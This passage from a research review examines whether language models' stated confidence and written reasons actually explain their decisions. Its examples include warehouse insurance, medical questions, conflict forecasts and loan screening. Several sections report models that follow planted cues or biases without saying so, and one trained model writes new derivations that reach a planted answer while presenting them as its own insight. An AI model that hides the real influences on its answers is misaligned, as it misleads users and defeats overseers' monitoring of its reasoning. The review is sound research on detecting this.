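The pictures account for only part of the gap between estimates and choices. With every picture, the models bought the stock much more often than their own probabilities justified, and a large gap remained when Zheng removed the pictures. It also remained when the prompt instructed the models to use only their stated probability. Some of the excess buying may reflect a preference for risk, since the 80% switching point applies only to a model that maximizes its average payoff, and choosing the stock at a probability of 75% costs only 50 cents on average.

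Zheng attributes the pictures' effect to associative retrieval, in which a cheerful picture makes the model recall cheerful events, such as a rising share price, and these associations then bias its choice. To support this, Zheng compared different responses to the same picture. The model was more likely to buy the stock when the memories it recalled were more positive, although this held clearly only for positive pictures.

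Zheng also trained GPT-4o-mini further on thousands of invented news stories. The version trained on good financial news bought the stock 59% of the time, and the version trained on bad news bought it 34% of the time. Even restaurant reviews affected the choice, with the model buying 51% of the time after training on positive reviews and 42% after negative ones. These results show that the mood of background text can affect a financial choice. They are weaker evidence that it does so without affecting the model's stated probabilities, because the positive restaurant reviews also seem to have raised those.

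### What the gap could mean

In a discussion of Zheng's paper, Huang (2026) offers three explanations for why the model's choices go against its stated probabilities. Those probabilities may not be the beliefs that drive the choices. The pictures may change the model's risk tolerance. Or the choices may come from a process that doesn't use the probabilities at all. Huang thinks the last two explanations fit the results better, since the pictures had little effect on the probabilities.

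The timing of the questions complicates this. In the main experiment, the model made its choice soon after seeing the picture but stated its probability after seeing the stock's latest result. When Zheng asked for the probability right after the picture, the picture had a small but detectable effect on the probability too. Huang concludes that the context shapes both answers, and that a stated probability is also generated text and need not cause the choice.

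Zheng's results for very unpromising stocks help decide between the other two explanations. When the correct probability was below 25%, buying the stock meant giving up a certain gain of $3 for an average loss of at least $2.50, so a slightly greater appetite for risk should hardly matter. Yet the pictures had about the same effect as when the probability was above 75%, which suggests that the choice was made partly without using the estimate. Huang proposes measuring the change in risk appetite directly and making the model reason explicitly from its probability to its choice.

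Medical decisions can be used to test the first explanation, that stated beliefs are unreliable. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. Adding the diagnosis to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was really ill by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and by about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. If the stated probability had contained everything the model had inferred about the patient, adding the diagnosis shouldn't have improved the prediction.

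The decisions therefore contained information that the probabilities left out. A choice that contradicts the stated estimate can be better informed than the estimate, as the answer about Mount Davis was. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* gives another reason for caution in its title. In that 2026 study, models reported their confidence in an answer and could then commit to it or abstain. Confidence may partly measure readiness to act. If so, agreement between confidence and action is weaker evidence that the model judged the odds well.

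### Larger models and longer reasoning

Nobody appears to have repeated either main experiment on the newest reasoning models. In Zheng's own comparison, which comes closest, the pictures affected the GPT-5.4 models less than the older ones, and the GPT-5.4 models lost less money by departing from their stated probabilities.

Related experiments mostly agree. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models choose between gambles. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 usually chose the higher expected payoff and largely ignored the order of the options, while conversational models did neither. Where Ge and colleagues could compare versions of the same open model, the difference seemed to come from training in mathematical reasoning.

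The study also replaced the stated odds with a list of past payoffs, which is closer to a prompt full of retrieved cases. The conversational models' choices then moved much further from the best expected payoff, while those of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles and didn't ask the models for estimates, so it can't show whether the conversational models misread the odds or ignored them.

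In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, including screening for kidney disease. They asked for a probability in some questions and a decision in others, and they posed the same decision in equivalent forms. For example, if missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, the model should order a test whenever the probability of disease exceeds one third, and it should accept a bet that wins two points or loses one above that same threshold.

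For the most capable models, one probability the model stated predicted its other answers more than 90% as well as all its remaining answers combined. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested, also switched decisions close to the right probability in every form of the question. Weaker models often switched only at a higher probability when the question called the decision a bet.

Reasoning can bring a model's actions into line with its estimate even if the estimate doesn't improve. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small maze. They read the model's apparent location from its internal activity and inferred from its moves how much it valued each square. The belief-action gap is the value the model loses by not making the best move for its apparent location. It fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268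 after, while the location became harder to read. The size of the fall is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

The clearest contrary evidence comes from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* Their models could answer a hard question or abstain for zero points. A right answer earned one point and a wrong one cost a penalty that varied from 0.1 to 100. With a penalty of λ, answering is worthwhile only if

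confidence ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

When a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. At a penalty of 100, the threshold is 99%. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty was highest and their stated confidence was far below the threshold. On the hardest set of questions, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's decisions matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2's matched 18% of the time without reasoning and 12% with it, because reasoning made its confidence more accurate but it kept answering.

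This result may apply more to abstaining than to choosing. Wang and colleagues suspect that models have a deep-seated tendency to answer every question, and telling the models to use their confidence changed almost nothing. That tendency matters more when an insurer wants the model to say "neither" than when the insurer asks it to pick one of two warehouses.

Asking for the estimate and the choice separately can also miss errors that affect both. If three flooded cases from A's district raise the model's estimate of A's flood risk and also lead it to reject A, the two answers will agree. The warehouse experiment should therefore include two requests for the expected losses, one in a conversation that includes the past cases and one in a conversation that leaves them out. In the version where the surveyor's figures are enough to determine the expected losses, any difference between the two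 estimates shows that the cases distorted the calculation itself.

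## Tests of the written reasons

Most people who rely on a model's decision see only the decision and a paragraph of reasons, which researchers call a rationale. The 61% match between named attributes and fitted drivers came from models that gave a single attribute as their reason. A paragraph can mention the district, the drainage and the expected loss, so it needs other tests. Many newer models also write a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before the answer, and several of the tests examine that text.

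### Planted cues

A researcher can add something to the prompt that should not affect the answer, such as a form field that gives "B" as the expected choice, and ask the question again. If the answer changes to B, the researcher checks whether the written reasoning mentions the field.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) made this kind of test well known. In one version, the answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). Models then chose (A) more often on the new question and wrote explanations that didn't mention the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that models trained to reason at length also often used a cue without mentioning it.

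The rates depend on which answers a researcher counts. *CRoS* (2026) uses a strict definition:

acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning admits the cue's influence / all changed answers

A "changed answer" is one that was right without the cue and became the wrong answer that the cue suggested. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports rates for two models, both over all trials with a cue and over only the trials with a changed answer.

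| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with a cue | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Right answers that became wrong | 19 | 18 |
| Cue acknowledged, all trials | 13.0% | 75.0% |
| Cue acknowledged, answers that became wrong | 21.1% | 55.6% |

The two models were about equally easy to mislead, but Claude acknowledged the cue far more often. Its lead shrinks from 62 percentage points to about 35 when only the damaged answers are counted (10 of 18, against 4 of 19 for the other model). In the other trials, a model may have mentioned the cue only to reject it, which is useful to a reader but isn't an admission of influence.

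In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model 60 difficult science questions that it had previously answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, this time with a block of metadata in the prompt that contained a wrong answer. They measured the share of questions on which a model followed this cue without acknowledging it, then subtracted the share on which it chose the same wrong answer without the cue. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 to 38 points for GPT-5.5.

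How often a model followed the cue did not predict how often it left the cue out of its written reasons. Gemini 3 Flash followed the cue most often but ranked in the middle for leaving it out, while GPT-5.5 followed the cue only moderately often and left it out most.

Dhoot and colleagues also tested the open model OLMo 3 after successive stages of training. After training on example answers, it often worked out the right answer, flagged the conflict with the planted one and wrote that it would give the planted one anyway. After the next stage, training on pairs of better and worse answers, it was more likely to produce a new derivation that ended at the planted answer and present this as its own insight. Corrected for chance, the share of followed cues that the model did not acknowledge rose from 43% to 57%. Reasons of this second kind are the most worrying for an insurer because they look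 like a calculation.

Acknowledging a cue doesn't stop a model from following it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a wrong hint cut Claude 4.1 Opus's accuracy on medical questions from 89% to 20%, and ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell about as far. Claude acknowledged the wrong hint in 51 of 100 answers and followed it about 80% of the time either way. When the hint was correct, Claude got all 100 answers right and never acknowledged the hint.

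In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used cues that look more like retrieved cases, such as the three flooded warehouses, than a planted answer key does. In one scenario, the question concerned a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt also revealed the user's politics. This information came either as a short summary or as raw material such as emails and browsing history. It appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a search, with identical wording in both places.

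The researchers looked at answers that followed the user's preference and counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to do so. Reasoning that mentioned the user's politics but stated no intention to tailor the answer did not count. On all 15 open models, the rate was highest when the cue was a summary in the user's message and lowest when it was raw material from a tool. Retrieved cases reach a model in much the same way as that raw material, so they resemble the condition in which models stated the decision least often. The parallel is loose, because the cues concerned what the user would like to hear, not what had happened to similar buildings.

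### What a missing cue means

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that these tests mistake incomplete reasons for false ones. A model's answer depends on many things, and an explanation of a few sentences must omit most of them. They tested three small models with hints such as a Stanford professor's opinion. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the explanations didn't mention it, in line with earlier work.

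Zaman and Srivastava then sampled many explanations for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations from Gemma-3-4b mentioned the hint was close to 90%. For the other two models it stayed below 50%, and for hints in metadata, extra samples hardly raised it. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with more samples as a sign that many explanations leave out the hint because they are short.

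The 90% overstates how often an insurer would see the hint mentioned. If each explanation had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 1 − 0.87^16 = 89% of the time. But an insurer normally reads only one explanation, which in that case would omit the hint 87% of the time.

Their other evidence is stronger. They took explanations that omitted the hint, replaced the text with three dots and asked for the answer again. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. Where it changed, the written reasoning had helped produce the original answer even though it didn't mention the hint. A model might, for example, respond to the floods in A's district by dwelling on A's weak points, and then choose B because of what it has just written. The written reasons would affect the choice, but the insurer wouldn't learn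 from them that the floods had prompted them.

A planted-cue test also detects only the influence of the planted cue. If that cue doesn't change the answer, the test doesn't show whether the model's stated reasons are accurate on other points.

### Editing one concept at a time

Researchers can avoid artificial cues by changing facts that the file already contains. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, have a helper model list the concepts in a question, such as a job candidate's age or gender, and rewrite the question with one concept replaced or removed. The model under test answers each version 50 times. A concept's effect is the average, over its edits, of this sum:

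Σ P′(y) × ln(P′(y) / P(y))

P(y) is the probability of answer y before the edit and P′(y) is its probability afterwards. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the edit doesn't change the probabilities and grows as they shift. The helper model also counts how often the explanations present each concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the effects and these citation rates, so a model scores well if it mostly cites the concepts that affect its answers.

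Here is an invented example with the two warehouses. The prompt gives both flood probabilities and both damage figures, and it includes three flooded cases from A's district. The model picks A, the better choice, in only 20% of runs. When a researcher swaps the districts of A and B, it picks A in 60% of runs, so the effect of the district is

0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.8) = 0.66 − 0.28 = 0.38

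| Concept swapped | A chosen after the swap | Effect | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| District | 60% | 0.38 | 10% |
| Flood probability | 10% | 0.04 | 95% |
| Damage | 30% | 0.03 | 60% |

The correlation between the last two columns is −0.90. The explanations cite flood probability, while the district has most of the effect on the decision. (The example needs damage as a third concept because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1.) Faithfulness measures whether a model reports its reasons, not whether the reasons are good. If the model cited the district in 95% of its explanations and the other two concepts in 10%, the score would be almost exactly 1, even though the model would still be rejecting the better warehouse.

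Matton and colleagues applied the method to three older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One medical question described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and asked for the best long-term treatment. The table has some of the results for Claude.

| Information about the patient | Effect | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
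| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

Over 30 medical questions, the average scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude, with margins of error so wide that the order could easily be different. The score also doesn't show which concept an explanation omits. On questions designed to elicit social bias, GPT-3.5 scored highest, but it was also more likely than GPT-4o to conceal a bias. GPT-4o more often omitted that it had declined to choose because the question mentioned someone's identity.

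The method can miss an influence when two concepts carry the same information, a problem that Matton and colleagues acknowledge. If a warehouse's file includes both its street and its district, a model can infer the district after an edit removes it, so the district will appear to have little effect. The correlation also ignores how often the model cites concepts overall. A model that cited the district in 3% of its explanations and everything else in 1% could get a perfect score even though readers would learn almost nothing from its explanations.

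In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) use concept edits to search for influences that nobody has thought to test. A language model reads some of the files and proposes features that might matter. For each feature, the researchers produce pairs of files, with the feature present or emphasised in one and absent or reduced in the other. They count the feature as influential only if clearly more decisions flip in one direction than in the other. They then drop any feature that the tested model cites in more than 30% of the flipped decisions.

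The search covered seven models that screened job candidates, loan applications and university applicants. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped decisions. In one pair of answers, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

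Geographic proximity is the closest feature in this search to a district. It changed hiring decisions, but the models discussed it openly enough for the researchers to drop it from their list. Models may well mention location when it sounds like a respectable reason, as distance from the workplace does in hiring. The 30% limit is lenient, though, because a model could leave a feature out of its written reasons for most of the decisions that feature changed and still pass. The check also counts dismissals as mentions. Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes described an applicant's demographics as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", which would pass even if they had affected the decision.

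This search also suggests that results from planted cues may not carry over to ordinary features. Chua and Evans found that reasoning models acknowledged planted cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model with a conventional one built on the same base model. Of the features that affected loan decisions, their search dropped 97.0% for the reasoning model and 97.2% for the conventional one because the models had cited them. Training in reasoning therefore made no visible difference to how openly the models disclosed the influence of ordinary features.

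### Comparing reasons with a reference

Tests that use planted cues or concept edits require running the model again. Someone who has only the finished rationales can instead compare them with an independent account of what matters in each case.

Patil (2025), in *Framework for Machine Evaluation of Reasoning Completeness in Large Language Models*, used a logistic regression to predict labels from words. For each text, Patil picked the regression's five most influential words and checked how many appeared in DeepSeek-R1's rationale. Supporting words count towards the label, and contradicting words count against it. The table gives the average share of each kind that DeepSeek cited, separately for its right and wrong answers.

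| Task | Supporting, right | Supporting, wrong | Contradicting, right | Contradicting, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia topics | 52% | 30% | 13% | 22% |
| News topics | 53% | 48% | 16% | 25% |
| Film reviews | 37% | 25% | 18% | 22% |
| Emotions | 42% | 35% | 37% | 35% |

Rationales for right answers cited more supporting words in all four tasks. Rationales for wrong answers cited more contradicting words in three tasks, but in the emotion task the share of contradicting words was about the same for right and wrong answers. The texts themselves may explain part of this pattern, because a text with words that support different answers is easier to get wrong and harder to discuss without citing both kinds of words.

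The regression had no part in DeepSeek's decisions, so a match between the regression and DeepSeek's stated reasons doesn't show what led to those decisions. The regression can also share the fault that an insurer is looking for. If its data include the district but not the ground, it may give the district a large weight as a proxy for the ground, and a rationale for rejecting A because of its district would then earn credit for citing a supporting feature.

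*GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference closer to a calculated risk. A model receives a picture of a room and an instruction for a household robot, and decides whether the action is safe. In one picture, lighting a candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and placing it on the windowsill could set fire to the curtains. Trained annotators rated the likelihood and the severity of an accident from 1 to 5 for each hazardous instruction. The researchers kept an instruction as unsafe if the product of the two ratings was at least 9.

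The researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model had to describe the scene, state the relevant safety knowledge, predict the outcome and then give a verdict. For each of the 19,136 wrong verdicts, GPT-5.2 checked whether the rationale named the right cue, whether it applied the right rule, and whether the verdict followed from the risk that the rationale described. The table sorts the errors by the first check that failed.

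| First failure | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | 76.1% | Approved leaving a platter of meat and cheese on a balcony without mentioning the hot sun |
| Rule | 21.6% | Noticed paper napkins and a warming tray but not the danger of fire |
| Verdict | 1.3% | Described a risk of electric shock from a plugged-in lamp, then answered "Safe" |
| None | 1.0% | Called emptying a grill's drip pan safe as long as the grease was cool |

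The 1.3% counts only errors that had passed the first two checks. Across all errors, the verdict contradicted the stated risk in 6.9% of cases. When these models were wrong, they had usually described a dangerous situation as safe and then called it safe, or described a danger that wasn't there and then warned about it.

Verdicts in *GuardianBench* seem to match the model's descriptions of the risk much better than its predictions matched its stated rules on the two-column maps. But those predictions and rules came from separate runs. In *GuardianBench*, the verdict comes at the end of the text that describes the risk, so the model can continue in line with what it has already written.

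Agreement within one text also doesn't show that the assessment came first. Each picture in the benchmark goes with one safe and one unsafe instruction, and the 13 models in the main comparison gave both instructions the same verdict, usually "Safe", in an average of 70% of pairs. A model may have approved the platter because it overlooked the sun, or it may have tended to approve almost anything and described the balcony accordingly. The judge would code the rationale as missing the cue in either case, and Lu and colleagues don't claim that their categories identify the underlying causes. They also audited only wrong verdicts, so the study doesn't measure how often a right verdict came with the wrong cue.

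### Different errors behind the same text

Suppose a model rejects warehouse A and writes, "A has poor drainage and is likely to flood, so B is the safer choice," but the surveyor's report describes A's drainage as good. The model may have chosen B because of the three floods in A's district and added the drainage as a justification. Or it may have misread the report and chosen B because of that. The written reason is the same and supports the choice in both cases, but it is misleading in the first and an accurate account of a bad assessment in the second.

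An insurer who checks the sentence against the report will find that the drainage claim is false, but not which of the two errors produced it. If it was the first, moving the past floods to another district should reverse the choice, and rewriting the report more clearly should leave it unchanged. If it was the second, only the clearer report should reverse the choice.

Checking the facts won't help if every statement in the rationale is true. The model could write that a flood would cost 2 million at A and 1.5 million at B, which is true and relevant, even if it actually rejected A because of its district. Similarly, Claude gave two readings of the same debt-to-income ratio. Each answer was plausible alone, and the researchers saw the problem only when they compared the two.

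A more attentive reader may not do much better. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna read prompts and answers and rate how far each answer had been tailored to the user's preferences. When Luna also saw the answering model's reasoning, its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.73, well above guessing but far from reliable. Including the reasoning raised the score by at most 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool, as a retrieved case might.

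## Region and category in applied risk judgements

Language models learn from their training text to associate some places and trades with danger, such as Sudan with war and telemarketing with fraud. The name of a region or category alone can therefore affect a model's judgement, even before it is given any past cases. In several applied studies, models' answers followed region or category closely. Whether that was a mistake depends on what else the prompt contained, and some of the studies conclude more than their designs support.

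### Forecasting conflict by country

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two older models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, to predict whether armed conflict would escalate in 22 countries. Escalation meant that conflict deaths over 30 days exceeded 130% of their recent level. The first prompt contained only the country's name and the dates. The test covered 30 periods per country, 660 in all, and violence escalated in 132 of them.

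Nemkova grouped the countries by the number of English-language news articles per recorded conflict event, which ranged from 0.29 for Myanmar to 63.9 for Israel. For the seven countries with the least coverage, which include Myanmar, Somalia and Yemen, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 periods, but it happened in 53. For the four with the most coverage (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), GPT-4o never predicted escalation, though it happened five times. Nemkova concludes that the models categorise conflicts instead of forecasting them, and suggests that uneven news coverage in their training data is the reason.

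The results for individual countries support the first claim better than the second. They imply that Llama gave the same answer in all 30 periods for 18 of the 22 countries, and that GPT-4o did so for 14. But a lack of news can't be the whole explanation, because Llama also predicted escalation every time for Israel, the most heavily covered country, and for Ukraine, which had more articles than any other.

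Giving one answer per country is not an error in itself, just as it is not an error to go by district when nothing else is known. But the models chose the wrong answers, because escalation occurred in fewer than half of each country's periods and "no" was always more likely to be correct. Llama may also have confused high violence with rising violence. It predicted escalation in every period for Ukraine and Myanmar, where it happened 3 times out of 30, and never for Lebanon, where it happened 8 times.

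To test whether facts would help, Nemkova added the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months. The comparison was a logistic regression trained on earlier periods without information about the country. The table, calculated from the published results, shows the share of escalations each method predicted and the share of other periods in which it raised a false alarm. For a useful forecast, the first share is well above the second.

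| Method | Escalations predicted, all countries | False alarms, all countries | Escalations predicted, seven least covered | False alarms, seven least covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, country only | 83% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama, with event counts | 32% | 30% | 40% | 31% |
| GPT-4o, country only | 52% | 39% | 60% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 18% | 25% | 15% | 22% |
| Logistic regression | 59% | 34% | 64% | 53% |

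In the seven least covered countries, Llama began to distinguish escalations slightly from other periods when it was given the counts. Nemkova reports that the counts made Llama worse there, and its F1, the study's main score, did fall from 0.403 to 0.342. But F1 gives no credit for correctly predicting calm, and always answering "yes" also scores 0.403. Across all 22 countries, however, the counts removed nearly all of Llama's ability to tell escalations from other periods, and GPT-4o did worse than guessing.

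The models' failures seem to come from poor use of the evidence, although Nemkova attributes them to fixed beliefs about countries that override it. Once Llama had the counts, it predicted escalation in only 70 of the 210 periods in the least covered countries, so the counts clearly displaced its answer by country. The regression also had an easier task because it used eleven measures from the latest 30 days, including deaths, and had learned from 968 earlier cases, while the models had three older counts of events. An insurer who adds a surveyor's report to the prompt may likewise find that the model stops judging by district and still gets the risk wrong.

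### Neighbourhood names

*Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026) separates the effect of a place's name from that of its location. Seven models rated the safety of 186 neighbourhoods in Chicago and Los Angeles. Names accounted for nearly all the variation in the ratings. When the open models had only a neighbourhood's coordinates, their ratings barely differed from place to place, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.15. The standard deviations for frontier-scale models were 0.67 to 0.91, so these larger models could infer something from the location itself.

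In Los Angeles, all seven models gave lower ratings to neighbourhoods with more Hispanic residents, even after the researchers accounted for crime and income. In Chicago, the ratings fell as the share of Black residents rose, but that share is so closely correlated with crime (0.75) that the study could not separate their effects.

The names also carried accurate information about crime, so hiding them would remove the stereotype but also make the models less accurate. In the warehouse problem, a survey of the ground can replace the district, but a neighbourhood's name may stand for many things at once, and nobody can survey them all.

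This is the most direct evidence that a region's name can change a model's risk rating beyond what the measured risks explain. However, it covers only ratings of single places, while an insurer's model has to choose between two options, given past cases.

### Stocks judged by country and sector

In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) examined language models' reasoning as well as their answers. Each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index by how likely each was to beat the market. They list 22 kinds of error, with an example of each.

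In one example, a model used data about a country to represent the overall risk of a multinational company. Spanish data might be a fair proxy for a firm that does all its business in Spain, but a multinational can earn most of its money elsewhere, so data about one country may be a poor measure of its risk. Of the examples in the applied studies, this is the closest to rejecting a warehouse because of its district.

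In another example, a model gave every bank a score of 0.85, using the category instead of calculating a score for each bank. The model may have treated all banks as equally promising, or it may have skipped scoring them separately. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk favour the second reading, since they classify the error as using a default output. In a third example, the model could not break down its score of 0.72 into factors and weights. Nobody can tell from such a score whether the company's country or sector influenced it.

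Some reliance on category was deliberate. One version of the prompt told the models to base 15% of each score on the growth and outlook of the company's industry. An outlook for banking is a reasonable part of a bank's score, but it can't distinguish one bank from another.

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk decline to give error rates because the rates would depend heavily on the prompt, the model and chance. This is a better reason to report a separate rate for each prompt and model than to report none. They do say that reasoning failures became less common over the ten months.

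The scores could be profitable despite the errors. The researchers simulated buying the five stocks with the highest scores and betting against the five with the lowest. With a simple question, this strategy beat the index by 0.35% a month, which they could not distinguish from zero. With the detailed prompt, it beat the index by 2.24% a month, though the same kinds of error still occurred. Good returns over ten months therefore don't show that the reasons behind the scores were sound.

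Larger tests have also found differences between sectors. In *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025), four of six models showed a statistically significant gap between the sectors each model favored most and least. The test compares the two extremes for each model, which makes a gap easier to find than if the researchers had chosen the two sectors in advance.

*The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.1 score 3,575 company filings while playing nine roles, such as risk manager or short seller. Energy companies received the lowest average scores in every role but one. As a risk manager, the model gave them an average of −0.355, compared with −0.303 across all sectors. The role made a much larger difference, with the highest and lowest scores for the same filing typically more than 0.5 apart. Energy companies may have had worse news to report, in which case a lower score would be correct.

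### Risk rationales from a category name

Card networks sort businesses into more than 800 merchant categories, such as grocery stores or inbound telemarketing. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models only the category names and codes. For each of five risk levels, from very low to very high, each model had to pick three typical categories and explain the level in terms of fraud, refunds, regulation and similar factors.

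Twenty-six experts from the payments industry rated the rationales. The researchers also compared the models' risk levels with four years of transaction data. The second column shows the rank correlation between the two, where 1 would mean that the model ranked its categories in the same order as the data.

| Model | Experts' rating out of 10 | Correlation with transaction data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 8.88 | 0.77 |
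| GPT-5.1 | 8.81 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.20 | 0.69 |
| Grok 4 | 8.05 | 0.61 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 7.73 | 0.49 |

These results show that category is a useful proxy for risk and that models rank categories fairly well. All five put grocery stores in the lowest level, for example. If an insurer knew only the trades of two businesses, a model's ranking would be better than a guess. However, some placements were badly wrong, putting categories that had low risk in the data at the highest level. Each correlation is also based on only 15 categories, which the model chose itself, so the differences between models are uncertain.

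The experts' ratings are a poor guide to accuracy. They rated GPT-5.1 within 0.07 points of Claude, but its correlation with the data was the second lowest. When the models graded the rationales, their scores were an average of 0.46 points higher than the experts'. An insurer that uses one model to check another's rationales may therefore approve too many of them.

The models wrote persuasive accounts of fraud and refunds without seeing any merchant's record. Even when a model has a record, it could write such an account without relying on it. If it rejects a restaurant because of "frequent chargebacks" (payments the bank reverses after a dispute), the phrase may describe that restaurant or restaurants in general. A reader has to check the restaurant's file to find out which.

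The study can't show that a model would ignore a merchant's own record in favour of its category, because the prompt didn't include that record. Testing this would require merchants whose records contradict their category's reputation, such as a telemarketer with almost no disputes and a grocer with many.

### Choices within one region and category

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) is evidence that models don't need a region or category to tell good options from bad ones. The study used 30 projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. All were American technology ventures, so neither country nor broad category could separate them. Because fundraising was still under way, no model could have read about the results.

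Each model read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted which of two projects would raise more money. It judged all 435 pairs in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and the researchers ranked the projects by their number of wins. They also recruited 346 managers, who divided the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with business-school training, who ranked all 30 projects.

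| Forecaster | Pairs in the right order | Correlation with the actual ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 67% | 0.45 |
| The managers combined | 56% | 0.19 |
| Weakest investor | 52% | 0.04 |

Guessing would put 50% of pairs in the right order. The gap between Gemini and the managers is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence that Gemini beat the best investor is weaker (p = 0.063). The managers did better on another measure, with their five highest-ranked projects raising 85% as much as the five most successful ones, against 50% for the best investor's picks. The 79% describes a ranking built from hundreds of answers, and a single answer about one pair may be less reliable.

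Csaszar and colleagues argue that the models must have relied on more than surface-level pattern matching, because the projects were new and the models outperformed experienced people. The novelty of the projects is weak evidence for this, since a new project can still resemble old ones. Crowdfunding also depends on public appeal, which visible features of a product may predict quite well. The models wrote an analysis before each choice, but the researchers didn't code those analyses, so it is unknown which features the choices depended on.

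For the insurer, this is like comparing two warehouses in the same district. A model that succeeds at this comparison can use information other than the district, but it might still ignore that information when one warehouse is in a district with three past floods.

### Stable answers about counties

*AutoMARS* (Quan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is entirely about comparing regions. Its system uses several copies of GPT-5 to decide which of two counties poses the greater risk to a supply chain. Separate agents collect data on population, disasters, the environment and traffic. Another agent combines their reports, and a final one checks the result.

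The researchers tested three pairs of counties near Atlanta, running each pair 20 times in each order. In five of the six sets of runs, the system picked the same county every time. In the sixth, it picked one county 85% of the time. Reversing the order never changed the majority answer. This consistency is a strength, because order strongly affected small models' choices between rivers and mountains.

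But a bad rule can give equally stable answers. A model that always rejected warehouses in A's district would give the same answer in every run. In all three pairs, the system picked the county with more residents, and a rule based only on population would have made the same choice every time. Busier counties may well be riskier, so the repeated runs can't distinguish such a rule from a sound assessment of risk. Quan and colleagues did not compare the answers with later losses or disruptions.

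In the worked example, the system rated Cobb County riskier than Paulding County, partly because Cobb had about 30 industrial plants and Paulding about 7. But Cobb has over four times as many people, so the two counties have almost the same number of plants per resident. Severe weather caused about $37 million of damage in each county in 2023, so damage per resident was more than four times as high in Paulding. However, Cobb scored higher on a federal index of natural hazards (94 against 70).

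The system gave the traffic figures little weight after the checking agent detected that they weren't adjusted for population, but its final answer still relied on the environmental data and Cobb's larger population. A public agency might reasonably care about how many people are exposed, but a company placing one warehouse needs to know the chance and cost of damage to that warehouse, neither of which rises merely because more people live in the county.

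The ranking of five counties also stayed much the same when the researchers replaced GPT-5 with two smaller versions. They take this as a sign that the system captures lasting characteristics of the regions. The three models could equally be making the same mistake, since they come from one developer and were given the same unadjusted totals.

### Partial matches in lending and grants

No study found so far codes the errors in the reasons a system gives when it compares loans, grants, aid projects or insurance risks using retrieved cases. Several studies use part of this design.

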